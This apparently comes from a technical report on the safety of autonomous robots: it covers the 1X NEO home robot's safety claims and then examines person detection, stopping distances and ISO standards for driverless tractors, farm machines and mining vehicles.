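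In 1X's launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) describe owners scheduling chores and coming back to a cleaner home, or relaxing nearby while NEO works, so they do not present it as a robot that an adult must watch. They call it the safest humanoid on earth but cite no independent test. SMARTmania reports that in an early trial by journalists, a person controlled all of NEO's movements remotely, and the robot nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

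The limits on tasks are more cautious. In a disclaimer to *Neo Cooking with Nick*, an article about a prototype that cooked a steak, 1X states that NEO will not cook for its first users because it should gain experience with safer tasks before it handles sharp or hot objects. SMARTmania also reports that cooking is blocked at first. This avoids the hazards of cooking for now, but 1X will still need a safety argument for cooking, because experience with laundry provides little evidence about handling hot water.

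The product specification lists no safety certification and does not mention ISO 13482 or UL 3300. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), product specifications are a "general illustration" and not a warranty, so a customer cannot treat the HIC figure as a guaranteed limit. The terms restrict NEO to personal, domestic use but set no conditions on supervision or on children in the home. Any such conditions would have to appear in the manual or the Terms of Sale, which 1X presents only at the time of purchase.

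## How do the methods carry over to farm and off-road machines?

The methods of ISO 21448 carry over to farm, construction and mining machines, but a detector on such a machine has to find people much farther away, and often behind leaves or dust. A farm, like a household, cannot keep untrained people away from its robots, which may weigh ten tonnes. A mine can avoid much of the difficulty by keeping people out of the area where its machines drive, but this is usually not possible in an open field.

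### Few people and heavy machines

A tractor may work for weeks without meeting anyone, but if it runs somebody over, it will probably kill them. Rare encounters also make evidence scarce. If 40 driverless tractors each work 1,000 hours a year and meet one person in 1,000 hours, they record 40 encounters a year. The 40 pallet trucks record about 2,200 a day. (All figures for the tractors are illustrative.)

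In *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025) point out that a farm machine also does two jobs at once. It drives while it mows, sows or threshes, and the work usually dictates the speed and the path. The team, which includes engineers from the machine maker CLAAS, argues that operating domains written for roads are therefore incomplete because they leave out the work. In the hazard analysis, "failing to stop for a person" has to cover the tool as well as the wheels, because a mower that halts in front of a walker can still injure them if its blades are turning.

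### Stopping distance of a tractor

Suppose a tractor pulls a cultivator at 5 m/s (18 km/h). It needs one second from the first image of a person until the brakes take hold, and then slows at 3 m/s² on dry, level soil. With speed *v*, reaction time *T* and deceleration *a*, its stopping distance is

*D* = *vT* + *v*²/2*a* = 5 + 4.2 = 9.2 m

The pallet truck needed 1.05 m. Wet soil might halve the deceleration, and a 10% downhill slope reduces it by almost another 1 m/s². The required detection range in the table also includes the distance a person walks towards the tractor at 1.6 m/s, and 3 m because the camera is on the cab roof, behind the tractor's nose.

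| Ground | Deceleration | Stopping distance | Person's approach | Required detection range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, level | 3 m/s² | 9 m | 4 m | 16 m |
| Wet, level | 1.5 m/s² | 13 m | 7 m | 23 m |
| Wet, 10% downhill | 0.52 m/s² | 29 m | 17 m | 49 m |

On a 16% slope, the tractor would not stop at all on wet soil. Slowing to 2 m/s cuts the range in the last row from 49 m to 17 m, so driving more slowly is again the most reliable remedy, although cultivating then takes two and a half times as long.

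A tractor's maker cannot measure the soil in every field every day. Felske and colleagues describe how AMSP-06, a NATO standard for military vehicles, handles a similar problem. Its users can label each terrain value as measured, inferred or notional, and they calculate the probability that a vehicle will get across. A tractor could use these labels to slow down where its map shows dry ground but the value is only inferred.

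### What hides a person in a field

At these distances a person takes up little of the image. With the focal length of 600 pixels used for the pallet truck, an adult 1.7 m tall is 44 pixels high at 23 m and 21 pixels high at 49 m. If crop plants hide everything below the chin, about 7 and 3 pixels remain visible. A longer lens would enlarge the head in the image, but the plants would still hide the rest of the body.

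Part 2 of ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), the main standard for automated farm machines, lists typical reasons why a machine fails to detect people, detects them late, or misjudges what or where they are. The table gives a selection of these reasons, and its last column shows how ISO 21448 would probably classify each one.

| Reason | Effect | Class under ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|
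| Crops, dust, fog, snow or rain | Hide the person or blur their outline | Triggering condition |
| Direct or reflected sunlight, darkness, shadows | Make results unreliable | Triggering condition |
| Uneven ground | Tilts the scanning plane into the soil or the sky | Triggering condition |
| Person as warm as the surroundings | Thermal sensor does not register them | Triggering condition |
| Person the same colour as the background | Camera cannot separate the two | Triggering condition |
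| Inadequate training or validation of the model | Detector classifies the person wrongly | Functional insufficiency |
| Sensor shaken out of alignment | Machine puts the person in the wrong place | Usually a fault |
| Erratic power supply | Sensor or computer works intermittently | Fault |

ISO puts in one list the problems that road-vehicle engineers divide between two standards. This is sensible for a designer who wants to overlook nothing, but the problems still need different remedies. For example, a better power supply will not improve a detector that was trained on too few examples of people in maize.

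Small tilts matter more at long range. Suppose a scanner on a tractor sweeps a plane 0.5 m above the ground. If the tractor's nose rises by 3°, the plane is 1.7 m high at 23 m and passes over anyone shorter. If the nose dips by 3°, the beam hits the soil after 9.5 m.

Dust also dims distant objects more than near ones, because each metre of it removes a share of the remaining light. In a cloud that halves the light every 10 m, a camera receives 81% of the light from a person 3 m away but only 20% from a person 23 m away. A lidar's light crosses the cloud twice, so these figures fall to 66% and 4%, before counting the usual loss with distance. A real cloud is uneven and moves with the wind, so even the maker of an outdoor scanner with certified weather limits would need field tests in harvest dust.

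When the crop hides a person completely, a tractor that relies on optical sensors can only compensate by driving slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see. For a person standing still, the formula that limits a robot arm's speed gives the tractor a maximum of 2.7 m/s on wet, level soil if people come into view 5 m ahead, and 0.8 m/s if they come into view 1 m ahead. These limits may not protect someone lying between the rows, who may never come into view.

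### Evidence from orchards

*Comparing Apples and Oranges* (Pezzementi and Tabor, 2017) presented the first large benchmark for person detection in agriculture, made by the National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC) in the United States. The team filmed people in apple and orange orchards with stereo cameras on a tractor and a pickup truck. The benchmark has 76,000 labelled images of people and 19,000 without anyone. Additional data let a tester score a detector separately for people behind foliage, in motion, in unusual postures and at different distances. ISO 21448's search for triggering conditions calls for this breakdown. Pezzementi and Tabor tried three leading detectors from work on city streets and a neural network of their own that took in more of the surrounding image.

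Detectors have improved a great deal since then, so those baseline scores are out of date. The images are still useful for testing newer detectors, but results from orchards, which have trunks and open lanes, may not hold in standing maize.

The 19,000 empty images are also too few to establish how often a tractor would stop needlessly. Even a detector that raised no false alarms on them could, at 95% confidence, have a false-alarm rate as high as one in about 6,300 images. At ten images a second, that is one false alarm every ten or eleven minutes. ISO lists mistaking grass and crops for obstacles as a typical misclassification. A needless stop in a warehouse lasts seconds, but in a remote field somebody may have to drive out and restart the tractor. Developers of farm machines are therefore under more pressure to raise the detection threshold, which makes the detector miss more people.

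The lidar on the kiwifruit robots was certain to hit a 5 cm strip of a reflective vest only within about 3.6 m. A whole person in the open is much easier to hit, but somebody behind leaves may expose little more than a few such strips. The tractor needs a detection range of 16 to 49 m. If it had to rely on 3.6 m, with the lidar on its nose and the person standing still, it could drive at no more than 2.1 m/s on wet, level soil.

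### What the standards ask of perception

ISO 25119 covers the safety-related parts of control systems in tractors and farm machines, from the concept through hardware and software to later modifications. It grades them by agricultural performance level, a counterpart to the performance level (PL) in ISO 13849. Danish Standards' *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024) shows that the new farm standard cites the 2018 editions of three of ISO 25119's four parts, with amendments from 2020, and the 2019 edition of the other.

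In an early attempt to apply ISO 25119 to a camera, *Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures* (Ingibergsson, Schultz and Kraft, 2016) argued that the standard's performance level concerns whether the vision system is working, and that a separate standard should deal with how well it detects people. The paper described two automatic checks for a CLAAS stereo camera. The first required the image to use at least a tenth of the available brightness values, with enough variation between them. The second required the software to find more than 900 points of a marker board at a known place in the view. The checks caught a covered lens but passed images from partly covered ones. They would also pass a working camera system that missed a person in the crop.

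The separate standard that Ingibergsson and colleagues expected, ISO 18497, appeared in 2018, and ISO replaced it with four parts in July 2024. Part 2 requires the maker to provide "prevention of failures to detect, late detection, misclassification and errors in location", but also acknowledges that no sensing technology works perfectly in all conditions. Neither statement specifies how many misses are tolerable, and the annex on detection performance is only informative. According to BSI's *Agricultural machinery and tractors*, Part 4 sets out verification and validation principles meant to help people write more specific requirements. The series does not apply to forestry or to public roads, so it does not cover a tractor while it crosses a public road between two fields.

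ISO 17757 covers autonomous earth-moving and mining machines. The current edition, *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), which ISO confirmed in 2024, sorts perception failures into missed or late detection, detection of something that isn't there, wrong position and wrong classification. The first edition, *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017), also required the system to adapt when conditions change within stated limits, for example by slowing down, disabling operations or closing off areas. People or automatic systems could make these adjustments. This resembles the enforcement of operating limits that Koopman and Widen demand, though a mine has staff to help with it.

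The 2017 edition measured braking from the moment the brake system receives the command. If 0.7 seconds of the tractor's one-second delay pass before then, the brake test leaves out 3.5 m of travel, which the designer has to add to the detection range. According to ISO, the 2019 edition adapted the brake tests to autonomous operation and added material on electromagnetic compatibility, radio equipment and cybersecurity, but none of the main changes ISO lists concerns perception.

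| Standard | What it asks of perception | Relation to ISO 21448 (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 25119 | Reliable hardware and software in the control system | The cited editions are older |
| ISO 18497 | Prevention of missed, late and wrong detections, with known operating limits | Newer, but does not make it a binding reference |
| ISO 17757 | Treatment of four kinds of perception failure | Older |

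Part 2 of ISO 18497 was the best place to use the newer methods, but its binding references, which include ISO 12100, ISO 13849 and ISO 25119, omit both ISO 21448 and IEC 62998. A manufacturer could therefore follow every binding document without having to determine how often the detector misses a half-hidden person.

EU law is changing faster than the standards. According to Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues in *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in agriculture*, the Machinery Regulation is the first European legal act to include "autonomous mobile machinery". The European edition of ISO 18497 was written to support the 2006 directive that the Regulation replaces.

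### SOTIF analysis off the road

Farm and off-road machines have no SOTIF standard of their own, so engineers have begun to borrow the car industry's. *Ensuring Functional Safety and SOTIF Analysis for Autonomous Off-Highway Vehicles* first analyses faults under IEC 61508 and ISO 19014, which covers control systems in earth-moving machinery. It then adapts ISO 21448 to examine the perception system. This split between fault analysis and perception analysis is the same as in cars, which supports the view that the method needs little change.

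The *Safety and SOTIF Assessment Report* from AWARD, a European project on automated trucks and forklifts for harsh weather, describes proving-ground tests in St. Valentin, Austria, at a centre with an outdoor rain area. The project ran these tests before its field trials so that the trials would be safe. The tests are closer to logistics than to farming. AWARD's vehicles follow predefined routes. A tractor also follows planned lines, but the crop beside them can grow from ankle height to above a person's head within one season.

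Felske and colleagues propose a way to update the operating domain as such changes occur. They start from a German road-traffic model that sorts a scene into six layers: roads, infrastructure, temporary changes, moving objects, the environment and digital information. They add a seventh for the working process. The developer derives scenarios from the layers, compares them with the written operating domain and corrects whichever is incomplete. For example, if the domain allows crops up to 1 m high but a mowing scenario includes grass at 1.4 m, the developer has to change one of them. Felske and colleagues demonstrate the method on constructed examples. The method can reveal contradictions between the scenarios and the written domain, but it can't reveal a condition that is missing from both.

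Felske and colleagues describe a more practical document for mines, PR-5A, from the Earth Moving Equipment Safety Round Table, an industry group. It sets requirements for systems that prevent collisions, and covers dust, lighting and terrain as well as reversing and starting up. Its storyboards show situations such as a person stepping into a vehicle's path or a blind approach, along with the expected response and the ways that response can fail. A farm-machine maker could turn these storyboards into staged tests with few changes.

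### Mines and open fields

PR-5A arranges a mine's protective measures in nine layers, starting from basic operating practices. Detection technology belongs to the top three, so a mine does not have to rely on it alone. ISO 17757 also uses measures besides detection. Machines may run by themselves only in an *autonomous operating zone*, and a physical or electronic barrier controls which people and vehicles enter it. In the 2017 edition, the supervisor can stop every machine under their control at once, and the machines may move again only when an operator intervenes. The driverless forklift in Washington State, by contrast, restarted by itself. A person who has to approach a mining machine can put it in a mode that keeps it still until somebody on board acts.

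Keeping people out of the work area changes how good the detector has to be. The table is based on an assumed limit of one failure to stop for a person per million machine hours. The encounter rates are illustrative, and the last column uses the rule of three.

| Site | People in a machine's path | Highest tolerable miss rate | Staged encounters without a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine with access control | 1 in 100,000 hours | 1 in 10 | 30 |
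| Remote field | 1 in 1,000 hours | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Field with a footpath | 1 in 10 hours | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

In the mine, most of the evidence has to come from the gates. To show with 95% confidence that people get into a machine's path no more than once in 100,000 hours, the mine needs 300,000 machine-hours without an intrusion, which 50 trucks working 6,000 hours a year complete in one year. This is far more practical than proving a low accident rate, which takes a small fleet decades. However, the gate records omit anyone who got in unnoticed. A detector that misses one person in ten would also poorly protect a surveyor who enters by mistake, so a mine still has reason to improve it.

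A farm has no gate that reliably keeps people out of the area where a machine is working. Part 3 of *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024) covers systems that keep the machine inside its operating zone, but not the zone itself. A boundary set in satellite-positioning software stops the tractor at the hedge, but it doesn't stop a child from climbing into the field, and a warning notice doesn't protect someone already asleep in the grass. The farmer can close a footpath while the tractor works beside it, or walk the field first, but both measures depend on a person who may be tempted to skip them to finish before it rains.

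The safety argument for an open field has to rely on detecting people and limiting harm. A ten-tonne tractor at 5 m/s has 125,000 joules of kinetic energy, while a 300 kg weeding robot at 1 m/s has 150 joules. The small robot also stops in a much shorter distance, so it needs to detect people only a few metres ahead, but its tools can still injure someone and need guards. For heavy work that small robots can't do, the maker can restrict driverless operation to fields that have no footpaths and crops low enough for a person to be visible, and require a driver elsewhere.
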